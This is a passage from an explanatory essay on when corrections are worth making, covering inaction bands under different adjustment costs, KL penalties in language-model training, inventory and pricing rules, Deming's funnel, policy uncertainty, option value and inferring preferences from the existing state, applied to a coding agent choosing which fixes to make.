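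The shift persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer. Asking people to be consistent did not weaken it. Also offering $10 to the five most consistent people weakened the shift but did not eliminate it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue.

The same thing happened with judgments closer to those of a code reviewer. In the last experiment, 84 people acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from 33.3% to 4.12%, people became more likely to reject ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

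A cutoff based on cost should resist part of this drift. Whether a repair saves more than the 20 minutes it takes to review doesn't depend on how many worse faults there used to be, while asking whether a fault is "serious" encourages people to compare it with those faults. But someone still has to estimate the minutes, and those estimates could drift too. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that making one category rare changes how similar colors look to people, even when people aren't sorting the colors. Levari and colleagues' participants judged categories rather than costs, so we don't know whether estimates in minutes would drift less.

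Reviewers may be less inclined to exaggerate mild faults if they regularly look back at severe ones as reference examples. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* describes later work by Levari in which the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. This suggests that people judge each case against the range they have recently seen.

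Feedback also stops the drift, but it can make people overcorrect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people called more of the borderline dots blue. When told after each dot whether they were right, they called fewer of those dots blue.

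*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from studies of visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. People became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, especially if they received feedback after every trial. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated.

Some of this reluctance is sensible. Suppose a warning sign is four times as likely to appear when a fault is present as when it isn't. If half of all components are faulty, a component with the sign has an 80% chance of being faulty. If 6% are faulty, the chance is only 20%. An agent using the *p*\* formula should therefore need stronger evidence of a fault as faults become rarer, but it should not change its definition of a fault.

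Machine-learning systems may also drift in this direction. Albrecht and Spektor trained a tiny neural network with a short-term memory on 1,000 correctly labeled examples, half of them from a period when one category had become rare. On test data with the same imbalance, the network recognized only 61% of the rare category but nearly all of the common one. A large language model judging faults in code may behave differently because it is so much larger.

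Regular feedback is often unavailable outside the laboratory. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity cards, notes that if anyone knew the right answer for each card, no human would need to check it. A software team can at least measure the time saved by a sample of repairs and compare it with the agent's estimates. If repairs that the agent valued at 25 minutes save only 10, its estimates are too high, and it is making repairs that fall short of its 20-minute cutoff even though the cutoff hasn't changed.

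## Which kinds of cost create a cutoff, and which only make the fix smaller?

In the ten-fault example, every repair took 20 minutes to review, and the agent either made a repair or didn't. But many corrections vary in size: an agent can rewrite one line or fifty, and the cost may depend on how much it changes. Some costs then create a cutoff, so the agent ignores small problems, while others only lead it to correct every problem a little less.

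Suppose a workshop's saw cuts boards *x* millimeters too long, and the workers lose *ax*²/2 minutes per batch making them fit. Squaring the error is a reasonable approximation near any best setting, because a tiny departure from the best does almost no harm. Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner (2016), in *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs*, use the same approximation for investors whose holdings have drifted from the ideal mix. If a worker moves the saw by *d* millimeters before cutting the batch, the error that remains is *x* − *d*, so:

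total loss = *a*(*x* − *d*)²/2 + cost of moving the saw by *d*

In this example, *a* is 2, so an error of *x* millimeters wastes *x*² minutes. The example covers a single batch and leaves out the chance that the saw will drift again.

### Three costs and three rules

Suppose first that the worker has to stop the saw for *K* minutes to adjust it, however small the adjustment. Once the saw has stopped, moving it further costs nothing, so the worker should remove the whole error. The total loss is then *K*, compared with *ax*²/2 for leaving the saw alone. Adjusting is better when *ax*²/2 is greater than *K*, which means:

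|*x*| > √(2*K*/*a*)

With a nine-minute stop, the threshold is 3 millimeters.

Now suppose the saw can keep running, but the worker has to turn a stiff screw, which takes *c* minutes per millimeter. Turning it a little further saves *a*(*x* − *d*) minutes per millimeter. The worker should continue while this saving is more than *c* and stop when the remaining error is *c*/*a*. If the initial error is smaller than *c*/*a*, the worker should leave the screw alone. At six minutes per millimeter, the threshold is again 3 millimeters, but the worker now corrects a 4-millimeter error by only 1 millimeter.

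Finally, suppose the cost is *bd*²/2, perhaps because other machines tolerate a small shift but not a large one. Moving the saw a little further now costs *bd* minutes per millimeter, which starts at zero. The best correction is where the saving equals the cost, *a*(*x* − *d*) = *bd*, which gives:

*d* = *ax*/(*a* + *b*)

If *b* is 2, the worker should remove half of every error, including an error of a hundredth of a millimeter.

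| Error (mm) | Correction with a fixed cost of 9 minutes | Correction with a cost of 6 minutes per mm | Correction with a cost of *d*² minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The fixed and proportional costs each create an inaction band, a range of errors for which the best choice is to do nothing. Here it runs from 3 millimeters too short to 3 millimeters too long. The quadratic cost creates no band, however large it is. If *b* were 38, the worker would remove only a twentieth of each error but would still adjust the saw every time.

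### The price of the first small step

The three rules differ in what they charge for the smallest correction. The benefit of starting to correct an error shrinks with the error. A fixed cost still charges the full nine minutes for the first step, and a proportional cost still charges its full rate, so under either one, small enough errors aren't worth correcting. A quadratic cost charges almost nothing for the first step, so it creates no such band, and neither does any other cost that rises with a power of size greater than one. For example, large share purchases push up the price the buyer pays, and *Optimal Trading with Linear and (small) Non-Linear Costs* (2015) puts the resulting cost at roughly the 3/2 power of the trade's size, so that cost alone would not create a band.

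*Trading with Small Price Impact* (Moreau, Muhle-Karbe and Soner, 2014) compares all three kinds of cost for an investor. With a flat fee per trade, the investor should wait until the holdings reach the edge of a band around the ideal mix, then return all the way to the ideal. With a percentage fee, the investor should trade just enough to stay inside the band. If the cost grows with the square of the trading speed, the investor should trade continuously, moving gradually toward the ideal.

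In all three cases, the average squared distance from the ideal depends on the same few quantities, such as the market's volatility and the size of the trading cost. So an agent judged only on how close it stays to a target could look much the same under each kind of cost, even though it intervenes constantly under one and occasionally under another.

Real costs are often mixtures. If adjusting the saw takes a nine-minute stop plus six minutes per millimeter, the worker should ignore errors of up to 6 millimeters and reduce larger ones to 3. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues explain that investors who pay both a flat fee and a percentage should likewise trade only part of the way to their target. *Rebalancing with Linear and Quadratic Costs* (2014) finds that adding a quadratic cost to a proportional one still leaves a no-trade band. A designer who already has a quadratic penalty can therefore keep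 it and add a fixed or proportional charge to create a cutoff.

Whether a cost creates a cutoff also depends on how the benefit grows with the size of the repair. A proportional cost created a band for the saw because small errors do disproportionately little harm. If the benefit is also proportional to the size of the repair, the agent compares two rates, and size doesn't affect its decision. An agent charged two minutes per changed line will make a one-line edit worth three minutes and refuse a 50-line edit worth 80. If the charge is instead a fixed 20 minutes, it will refuse the one-line edit and make the 50-line one.

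### The same rules in statistics and engineering

Statisticians use these rules to decide how much of a noisy estimate to keep in a model. The raw estimate corresponds to the error *x*, and the value they keep corresponds to the correction *d*. The match is exact when the model's input variables are uncorrelated and on a common scale. *High dimensional thresholded regression and shrinkage effect* (2016) gives the formulas for two of the rules. A penalty on the number of nonzero values leads to hard thresholding, which drops small estimates and leaves large ones unchanged. A penalty on the absolute size of the values leads to soft thresholding, which drops small estimates and moves the others toward zero by a fixed amount. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the values, shrinks every estimate by the same proportion.

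*Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) applies hard thresholding, soft thresholding and ridge regression to the same five estimates. Hard thresholding at 0.5 keeps −0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 and sets the other two to zero. Soft thresholding at 0.5 also sets those two to zero, but it shrinks the remaining three to −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Ridge regression with a penalty weight of 1 halves all five and sets none to zero, because its penalty doesn't create a cutoff. Many people who use ridge regression therefore delete small values afterward using an arbitrary cutoff, according to *Variable selection via thresholding* (2025).

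Control engineers sometimes want to keep a machine's controls off for as long as possible, for example to save fuel. *Maximum Hands-Off Control* (2014) proposed charging for the total time the controls are on, however gently they are applied. This charge works like a fixed cost for each moment the controls are on. It is hard to optimize because it jumps as soon as the controls leave zero.

Engineers can often replace a fixed charge for acting with a charge proportional to effort, which is much easier to handle. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the two charges have exactly the same solutions. The controls are then either off or at full strength. The conditions fail for some simple systems, including an object steered only through its acceleration, so the substitution needs checking.

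### The penalty for departing from an earlier model

Developers often train a language model by scoring its responses with a reward and making high-scoring responses more likely. To stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward, they often subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. The standard penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

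objective = average reward − *β* × Σ *π*(*y*) log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))

Here *π*(*y*) is the probability of response *y* under the model in training, and *π*₀(*y*) is its probability under the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes *β* as setting the penalty for moving away from the reference. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training code usually spreads the penalty over the tokens (words or parts of words) in a response and adds the reward at the end.

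To find the best policy, consider making one response slightly more likely. This adds *r*(*y*), the reward for that response, and costs *β*(log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) + 1). At the optimum, the difference between the two must be the same for every response, or moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. So log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)) equals *r*(*y*)/*β* plus a constant, which gives:

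*π*\*(*y*) ∝ *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that this policy is the only optimum. He notes that control theorists published the same form in the 2000s and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Because of the exponential, any difference in reward, however small, shifts the probabilities. Suppose a coding model makes a needless edit 10% of the time and otherwise leaves the code alone, and the edit earns a slightly higher reward. The table shows how often the model would make the edit after training to the optimum. The last column uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, instead of KL divergence.

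| Extra reward for the edit | KL, *β* = 0.001 | KL, *β* = 0.04 | KL, *β* = 1 | Total variation, *β* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23.2% | 10.2% | 10.01% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 12.5% | 10.1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 57.5% | 10.9% | 100% |

A higher *β* makes the shift smaller but never eliminates it. *SAGE* (2026) proves an upper limit on the shift when rewarded responses are rare under the reference model. For an extra reward of 0.01 and a *β* of 0.04, the limit is 2.8 percentage points and the actual shift is 2.5.

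Near the reference model, KL divergence behaves like a quadratic cost. Raising the probability of the edit from 10% to 11% costs about a hundred times as much as raising it to 10.1%. Under total variation, which is a proportional cost, it costs exactly ten times as much. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the slopes of several such measures. The slope of KL divergence changes smoothly at the point of no change, while that of total variation jumps. The jump creates an inaction band, in which the probability of the edit stays the same if the extra reward is below *β*. Above *β*, the model switches to the edit completely, because the benefit and the cost are both proportional to the shift in probability.

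Developers don't usually choose *β* to reflect what edits cost other people. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for training on problems with checkable answers, and calls 1 far above the usual range. *Translation with Thought* (2026) got its best translations with values such as 0.001 and 0.005. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained models to write database queries, lowered *β* from 0.005 to zero during training and got better accuracy than with no penalty.

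The KL penalty also grows as the model's behavior departs from its predecessor's, whereas a penalty for intervening would compare each edit with leaving the code alone. If the predecessor made needless edits 60% of the time, the KL penalty would work against training the new model to stop.

Training can leave most of a model's choices almost unchanged even without a KL penalty, so that pattern alone doesn't show that the penalty creates an inaction band. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared models before and after training on reasoning problems. On competition mathematics, next-token probabilities barely moved at more than 83% of positions with one training method, which had no KL penalty, and at more than 98% with another.

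The model was already fairly certain at most of the unchanged positions, which may partly explain why they didn't change. An extra reward of 0.01 at a *β* of 0.04 multiplies the odds of an option by 1.28, but an option that had a 1 in 10,000 chance still has only about a 1 in 7,800 chance. Limits on how far each training update can go also matter. The Qwen team found that a tighter limit concentrated the changes in fewer positions in a smaller model.

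### Checking a penalty before relying on it

Many intervention costs have a large fixed part. A reviewer has to open a change, work out its context and run the tests even if only one line changed. Restarting a server takes as long for a small settings change as for a large one, and a brief interruption can break someone's concentration as thoroughly as a long one. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics uses fixed delivery costs to explain why firms let their stocks run down before reordering.

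Reading time is roughly proportional to the number of changed lines, and the work of updating programs that use a renamed function is roughly proportional to the number of those programs. The risk that simultaneous changes will conflict can grow faster than the number of changes, because two changes form only one pair that might conflict, while ten form 45.

Designers may still prefer a quadratic penalty because it is smooth and easy to work with. Macroeconomists made a similar choice, according to *Kinked Adjustment Costs and Aggregate Dynamics* (Bertola and Caballero, 1990). To match the smooth and sluggish movement of economic aggregates, macroeconomists adopted smooth, usually quadratic, adjustment costs. With these costs, firms respond partially to every shock.

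Suppose a designer wants to discourage a coding agent from making rewrites and charges it the square of the number of changed lines, divided by 100, in minutes. The charge is then 100 minutes for a 100-line rewrite and 0.01 minutes for a one-line edit, though a reviewer may spend 20 minutes on either. The agent will avoid rewrites and keep making trivial edits.

Before relying on a penalty to stop small fixes, a designer should therefore compare the penalty for the smallest change the system can make with what that change costs everyone else. A quadratic penalty does produce a cutoff if changes have a minimum size. If the saw moved only in steps of 1 millimeter, the quadratic penalty for the first step would be one minute, and the worker should ignore errors below 1 millimeter. But the step size would then determine the cutoff, and in code the smallest step is a single character. A flat penalty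 per change comes closer to the cost of a review, although it gives the agent a reason to bundle unrelated fixes together.

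## How far should something drift before it is corrected?

In the last section, the worker had to make a single decision about the saw. Most saws go out of adjustment again, so the worker needs a rule that also covers every later stop. Waiting longer means fewer stops but more badly cut boards.

Shops have the same problem with their stock. Suppose a shop pays a flat delivery fee for printer paper on top of the price per pack. Under an (s,S) rule, it orders nothing until its stock falls to a lower limit, s, and then orders enough to bring it back up to a higher level, S. With an s of 20 and an S of 100, a shop with 15 packs left orders 85. The economist Herbert Scarf published a proof in 1960 that a rule of this form is the best available. According to *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem*, the proof covers orders with a fixed cost plus a constant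 price per unit, as long as the shop's other costs are convex, meaning that each further step away from the best stock level adds at least as much cost as the step before. Without the flat fee, the shop would do better to top up constantly in small amounts.

### Deriving the band

Suppose that an error of *x* millimeters in the saw wastes *θx*² minutes a day, and that each stop takes *K* minutes and removes the whole error. Between stops the error wanders at random, equally likely to move in either direction, and its variance grows by *σ*² a day. The worker stops the saw when the error reaches *h* millimeters in either direction. The best *h* depends on how often the saw stops and how large its error is between stops.

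The squared error starts at zero and grows by *σ*² a day on average. The worker stops the saw when the squared error reaches *h*², so the average wait is *h*²/*σ*² days, and stops take up *Kσ*²/*h*² minutes a day.

Because the saw always restarts from zero, it spends more time near zero than near the limits. The share of time it spends at each error falls in a straight line from the center to the edges, and the average of *x*² over that triangle is *h*²/6. So:

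average cost per day = *θh*²/6 + *Kσ*²/*h*²

A wider band raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives:

*h*⁴ = 6*Kσ*²/*θ*

In *Price Setting with Menu Cost for Multi-Product Firms*, Alvarez and Lippi (2012) derive the same fourth root as a special case of their model of how firms change prices, and trace it to earlier work by Robert Barro, Avinash Dixit and others. The table gives the results when *θ* and *σ*² are both 1.

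| Length of a stop, *K* (minutes) | Limit, *h* (mm) | Average days between stops | Average cost per day (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.71 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.4 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

Even if a stop takes only 0.01 minutes (0.6 seconds), the worker should ignore errors of up to half a millimeter. Making stops 100 times shorter narrows the band by a factor of only 3.2, compared with a factor of 10 for a single decision.

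A steadier saw should have a narrower band, because each correction lasts longer. If the variance grew by only 0.01 a day, the limit for a one-minute stop would fall from 1.57 to 0.49 millimeters, but the worker would still stop the saw only about every 24 days.

The fourth root also limits the harm from a poor estimate of *K*. A worker who thinks a one-minute stop takes two minutes will use a band 19% too wide, which raises the average cost by 6%. Overestimating *K* tenfold raises it by 74%.

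### Why tiny costs justify wide bands

As in the last section, the harm grows with the square of the error, so small errors do very little harm, which economists call second-order. Tightening an already narrow band therefore prevents very little harm, while the number of stops rises quickly. If each stop takes 0.01 minutes, halving the band from its best width would cut waste by 0.03 minutes a day but add 0.12 minutes of stops.

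Economists use this reasoning to explain why prices stay the same for months. Changing a price incurs a "menu cost", named after the cost of printing a new menu. The profit curve is flat at its peak, where the price is ideal, so, as Alvarez and Lippi note, the first-order loss from a small pricing error is zero. Suppose a café loses 1% of its profit when its price is 10% away from the ideal, and the ideal price wanders with a standard deviation of 10% over a year. If new menus cost 0.1% of a year's profit, then by the formula the café should let its price drift almost 9% from the ideal in either direction before correcting it. It would print new menus about every nine months.

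This café would never make a small price change, but real shops often do. Alvarez and Lippi explain this with a model of firms that sell several products and pay one menu cost to change all their prices. Such a firm should wait until the sum of its squared pricing errors reaches a limit, then correct every price, including those that are only slightly wrong. In the model, the smallest price changes are the least common for a firm with two products and the most common for a firm with four or more. The model also fits US data in which firms with more products make smaller changes on average.

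A coding agent can use the same reasoning to decide which fixes to bundle. Once a serious fault justifies a 20-minute review, a small repair to the same code is worth including if it saves more time than it adds to the review.

### When the simple band is wrong

The formula assumes that the error is equally likely to drift either way, but a wearing blade might make each board slightly longer than the last. Suppose the error grows by exactly 1 millimeter a day and a stop takes one minute. If the worker always resets the error to zero, the best limit is 1.14 millimeters and the average loss is 1.31 minutes a day. The worker would do better to set the saw to cut 0.91 millimeters too short and let it drift until it cuts 0.91 millimeters too long, which reduces the average loss to 0.83 minutes a day. Similarly, a firm that expects steady inflation should set its price a little too high and let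 the ideal price catch up.

Waiting can also be wrong when errors compound. Waiting reduces the number of stops because random movements partly cancel out, but a leak that widens as water runs through it only gets worse. If one repair would end the leak for good and would cost the same at any time, delay only adds damage, so it is best to repair even a tiny leak at once unless the pipe will go out of use before the leak matters. If new leaks keep appearing, each repair prevents damage only for a limited time, and some tolerance makes sense again.

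How far something should drift before it is corrected also depends on how much time is left. *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (Del Castillo and Göb, 2019) describes a result by Crowder that the best limits widen as a production run nears its end, because a late correction has little time to bring any benefit. An agent maintaining software that will be switched off next month should likewise leave alone faults that it would otherwise fix.

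Finally, some errors do as much harm when they are small as when they are large. A password with one wrong character is as useless as one with ten, so the small size of such an error is no reason to delay correcting it.

### When free corrections do harm

Corrections can make things worse even when they are free, so the cost of a stop is not the only reason to wait. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel that drops marbles onto a target. Each marble lands a random distance from the point below the funnel. If nobody moves the funnel, the landing points have a variance of *σ*².

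Now suppose that someone moves the funnel after each drop to cancel the last error. If the first marble lands 3 centimeters to the right, they move the funnel 3 centimeters to the left. The next marble would have landed 1 centimeter to the right, so it now lands 2 centimeters to the left. They then move the funnel 2 centimeters to the right, which leaves it 1 centimeter left of center. The funnel's position is always the opposite of the last random error, so:

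landing point = new random error − previous random error

The two errors are independent, so their variances add up to 2*σ*², twice the variance without corrections. Moving the funnel by only half of each error would still raise the variance by a third.

The saw's error persists until someone removes it, unlike a marble's error, which doesn't help predict where the next marble will land. An agent that changes a server's settings after every slow response is treating the server like the saw, but random slowness is more like the marbles.

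Factory processes usually have both kinds of error. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published a rule for adjusting such processes in 1963. The rule forecasts the next deviation from a weighted average of past measurements, with recent ones counting most. The operator leaves the machine alone while the forecast stays between two lines on a chart. When the forecast crosses either line, the operator adjusts the machine to cancel the whole forecast deviation. Box and Alberto Luceño later called this a bounded adjustment chart.

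Del Castillo and Göb extended the rule to machines with two measurements and two controls. Their example is a simulated machine that polishes silicon wafers for computer chips, where each adjustment costs $1,000 in labor, lost production and restarting. The best band leads to about 24 adjustments per 100 wafers. Their figures imply that, compared with adjusting after every wafer, this raises the variance of the polishing rate by about a fifth and the variance of the wafers' unevenness by more than half. Even so, the total cost per wafer falls by more than 40%.

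Their results for other costs agree with the fourth-root rule. When the two measurements drift independently, raising the relative cost of an adjustment from 10 to 100 to 1,000 lengthens the average interval between adjustments from 6.4 to 20 to 62 wafers. Under the rule, the interval should grow by a factor of 3.2 with each tenfold increase in cost.

Engineers can also choose from a list of intervals and their corresponding deviations without specifying the cost of an adjustment. But their choice still implies a cost, just as LookOut's thresholds implied utilities.

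### How accurate a correction has to be

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman analyzed a more general form of this problem, in work on whether governments can steady the economy. Call the standard deviation of national income without the policy *σ*(disturbance), and that of the amount the policy adds or removes *σ*(policy). If *ρ* is the correlation between the two, then:

variance with the policy = *σ*(disturbance)² + *σ*(policy)² + 2*ρσ*(disturbance)*σ*(policy)

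The policy steadies income only if the last two terms add up to less than zero, which requires:

*ρ* < −*σ*(policy)/(2*σ*(disturbance))

The table shows the variance that remains, as a percentage of the variance without a policy.

| Correlation, *ρ* | Policy as large as the disturbance | Policy half as large |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 25% |
| −0.9 | 20% | 35% |
| −0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| −0.25 | 150% | 100% |
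| 0 | 200% | 125% |

The last row is Deming's funnel, where the corrections are as large as the errors but uncorrelated with them. A policy that usually pushes in the right direction can still do harm if its corrections are too large for its accuracy. For example, if the correlation between corrections and errors is −0.25, corrections as large as the errors raise the variance by half.

Friedman doubted that governments could be accurate enough. Okun's *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes Friedman's three sources of delay: it takes time to recognize a problem, time to act and time for the action to have an effect. By then the economy may need the opposite treatment. Friedman therefore wanted the money supply to grow at a fixed rate, whatever the economy was doing.

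The evidence for Friedman's rule is mixed, even as presented in *The Importance of Stable Money* (Bordo and Schwartz, 1983), which supports the rule. Friedman found that the rule would have done better than the Federal Reserve between the world wars. Most studies of the period from the Second World War to the mid-1960s found that the Federal Reserve did better. For the following decade, a simulation of nine industrial countries favored the rule again.

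Friedman's condition is hard to check because *ρ* involves what would have happened without the policy. Comparing the policy with later results doesn't help. Peston's *The Correlation between Targets and Instruments* (1972) shows that under ideal control the two are uncorrelated, because the policy has removed everything predictable and left only new shocks. So finding no correlation doesn't show that the corrections were useless.

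Peston also distinguishes between corrections that add variance and corrections that make a stable system unstable. Suppose half of any deviation carries over to the next period, when a new shock arrives. Without corrections, the variance of the deviations is 1.33 times that of the shocks. Canceling the half that will carry over lowers this ratio to 1. Subtracting the whole deviation raises the ratio back to 1.33, because half of the deviation would have disappeared anyway. Subtracting one and a half times the deviation makes the swings grow without limit.

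### Correcting less when the effect is uncertain

Even a well-timed correction may turn out stronger or weaker than intended. The economist William Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, worked out how a policymaker should allow for this. Suppose the gap to close is *D*, and each unit of policy closes *k* of it on average, with a standard deviation of *s*. If the harm is the square of the remaining gap, a policy of size *d* has an expected harm of:

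(*D* − *kd*)² + *s*²*d*²

Writing *V* for *s*/*k*, the best policy aims to close only this share of the gap:

1/(1 + *V*²)

In Okun's example, the standard deviation is half as large as the average effect, and the policymaker should aim to close four fifths of the gap. If the two are equal, the aim should be to close half.

Only uncertainty about the effect of acting has this result. If the policymaker is unsure how large the gap is, but the forecast is right on average and its error doesn't depend on the policy, the best response is the same as if the forecast were certain.

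Speaking as a central banker, Alan Blinder turned Brainard's result into a rule of thumb. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) reports it as working out what you would do if you were certain, "and then do less". The rule has exceptions. *Optimal Economic Stabilization Policy under Uncertainty* (2009) allows the policy's effect to be correlated with the disturbance. If a stimulus works best when demand is unexpectedly weak, it also reduces uncertainty, which is a reason to use more of it. Okun mentions Edward Prescott's point that a larger action reveals more about how well the policy works.

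Caution can also backfire because of how other people react. Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) show that when a central bank responds less to inflation, businesses and households stop expecting inflation to return to its target, which makes the bank's job harder. Cooper and Fischer (1972), in *Stabilization Policy and Lags*, conclude that variable delays are a reason to respond less vigorously but long delays are not, so the length of the delay matters less than Friedman's argument might suggest.

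Brainard's correction shrinks the response without creating a cutoff, because the term *s*²*d*² is a quadratic cost, like the one under which the worker adjusted the saw for every error, however small. A fixed cost still creates a cutoff when the effect is uncertain, and the uncertainty raises it. With a nine-minute stop and an error that wastes *x*² minutes in a single batch, the cutoff was 3 millimeters; if *V* is 0.5, it rises to about 3.4. Okun sees the same difference between two kinds of economic policy. A small tax change takes about as much of Congress's time as a large one, so it may not be worth making, while the Federal Reserve can take many small steps at little cost.

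Uncertainty does create a cutoff if every correction, whatever its size, adds an error of its own. Del Castillo and Göb cite a proof that the best rule is then to leave errors within a certain band alone, even when adjustments are free. Suppose that each adjustment of the saw misses its mark by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 millimeters. Adjusting then replaces the current squared error with one that averages 0.25, so for a single batch the worker should leave errors of less than 0.5 millimeters alone. Software edits carry a similar risk, because changing one character can break a program. If each edit has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that wastes 500 minutes, the agent should ignore problems that waste less than 10 minutes, even if nobody has to review its work.

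## What is leaving things alone worth?

The worker who left the saw alone saved only the time and trouble of adjusting it. In other cases, there can be more reasons to leave things as they are. The existing state may keep open a choice that acting would close, or show what people want. People and systems may rely on it, and it may be worth keeping for its own sake. Each of these reasons can raise the action threshold. But people also favor existing states for no good reason, so an agent needs a way to tell whether a state is valuable or people are just used to it.

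### Keeping a choice open

An irreversible change rules out a better-informed choice later. The value of keeping that choice open is called option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the idea for land that a planner could preserve or develop. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later popularized a similar idea for business investment.

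Suppose a maintenance agent finds an old data table that slows down every backup. Deleting it would save 20 minutes over the next month and 180 minutes after that. There is a 20% chance that someone will need the data later, in which case losing it would waste 600 minutes. The agent can't undo the deletion, but an audit at the end of the month will show whether anyone needs the data.

deleting now: 20 + 180 − 0.2 × 600 = 80 minutes

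waiting, then deleting only if nobody needs the data: 0.8 × 180 = 144 minutes

Deleting now is better than never deleting, but waiting a month is better than either because it gives up a month's savings to avoid the risk of a much larger loss.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one item a year. The item sells for $100 this year and for either $150 or $50 in every later year, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building now has an expected profit of $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. Pindyck counts that $386 as a cost of building now, which brings the full cost to $1,186, more than the $1,100 the factory is worth. If construction cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting.

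Option value is a poor reason to wait when waiting loses a lot or brings no information. If more than 100 of the 200 minutes saved came in the first month, the agent should delete the table immediately. Inaction can also be the irreversible choice, as when pollution is destroying an ecosystem and only acting would keep options open.

Often the agent can do better by making the change reversible. Suppose it moves the table to an archive, from which it can restore the data in five minutes, and deletes the archive after the audit. This saves 200 minutes if nobody needs the data and 15 if somebody does. The average is 163 minutes, more than it would save by waiting.

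### What the existing state reveals

In his 1929 book *The Thing*, the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to remove it. Chesterton advised refusing until the reformer can explain what the fence is for, because somebody took the trouble to build it and the reformer may have missed the reason.

Suppose half of the odd-looking lines in a program serve a purpose, and a coding agent recognizes the purpose 60% of the time. Out of 100 odd lines, 50 are useless and 20 serve a purpose that the agent misses. So when the agent sees no purpose in a line, the chance that it has one is 20 in 70, or 29%. If removing a useless line saves 10 minutes and removing a necessary one wastes 100, the agent should leave the line alone.

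In the example, investigating is worth about seven minutes at most, because knowing the answer for certain would let the agent save 10 minutes in 71% of cases. If investigating would take longer, the agent should leave the line alone without finding out what it does. Chesterton's rule puts no limit on the time spent investigating, and taken literally it would protect every fence whose purpose nobody remembers.

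*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns a similar idea into an algorithm. In its example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

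The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, describes the room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. It represents Alice's preferences as a weight on each feature. For any set of weights, it can work out how she would probably have behaved before the robot arrived. It assumes that she chooses almost at random between similar options but nearly always takes an option that is much better than the rest. The algorithm then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have left the room as the robot found it:

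*P*(present state given the weights) = Σ *P*(history given the weights)

It adjusts the weights to maximize this probability while accounting for a prior over them. Finally, it combines the inferred preferences with the reward for the assigned task, and the robot plans its route using the total.

A simpler calculation with only two possible Alices shows why time matters. Suppose an Alice who doesn't care about the vase has a 20% chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room, while one who does care has a 1% chance. If the robot starts out thinking both are equally likely, an intact vase raises the probability that she cares to 55% after one trip and 89% after ten.

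Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated worlds. In one, the robot went around the vase. In another, it had no assigned task but started picking apples after seeing two in a basket near some trees. It also put a battery into a toy train to keep it running, which two methods that penalize changes treated as a side effect to avoid. Information in the existing state can therefore be a reason to intervene as well as to leave things alone.

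The robot broke a vase that was nowhere near Alice's route, because the vase's survival was no evidence of her wishes. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the same vase because she might have walked past it. The method also needs a correct model of how the world works, and it can't infer preferences that people's actions didn't help to satisfy, such as the wish for oxygen in the air. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) places the method in a broader framework that treats the existing state as a choice people made from all possible states.

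The same limit applies to code. An odd line that has survived dozens of rewrites of the code around it is probably there for a reason. If nobody has opened the file since the line was added, its survival is only weak evidence that it serves a purpose.

### What others have built around it

People and systems adapt to existing arrangements, even accidental ones. A country might have started driving on the left for no good reason, but its road signs, cars and drivers' habits would still make switching expensive. Software engineers call the extreme case Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its makers promised.

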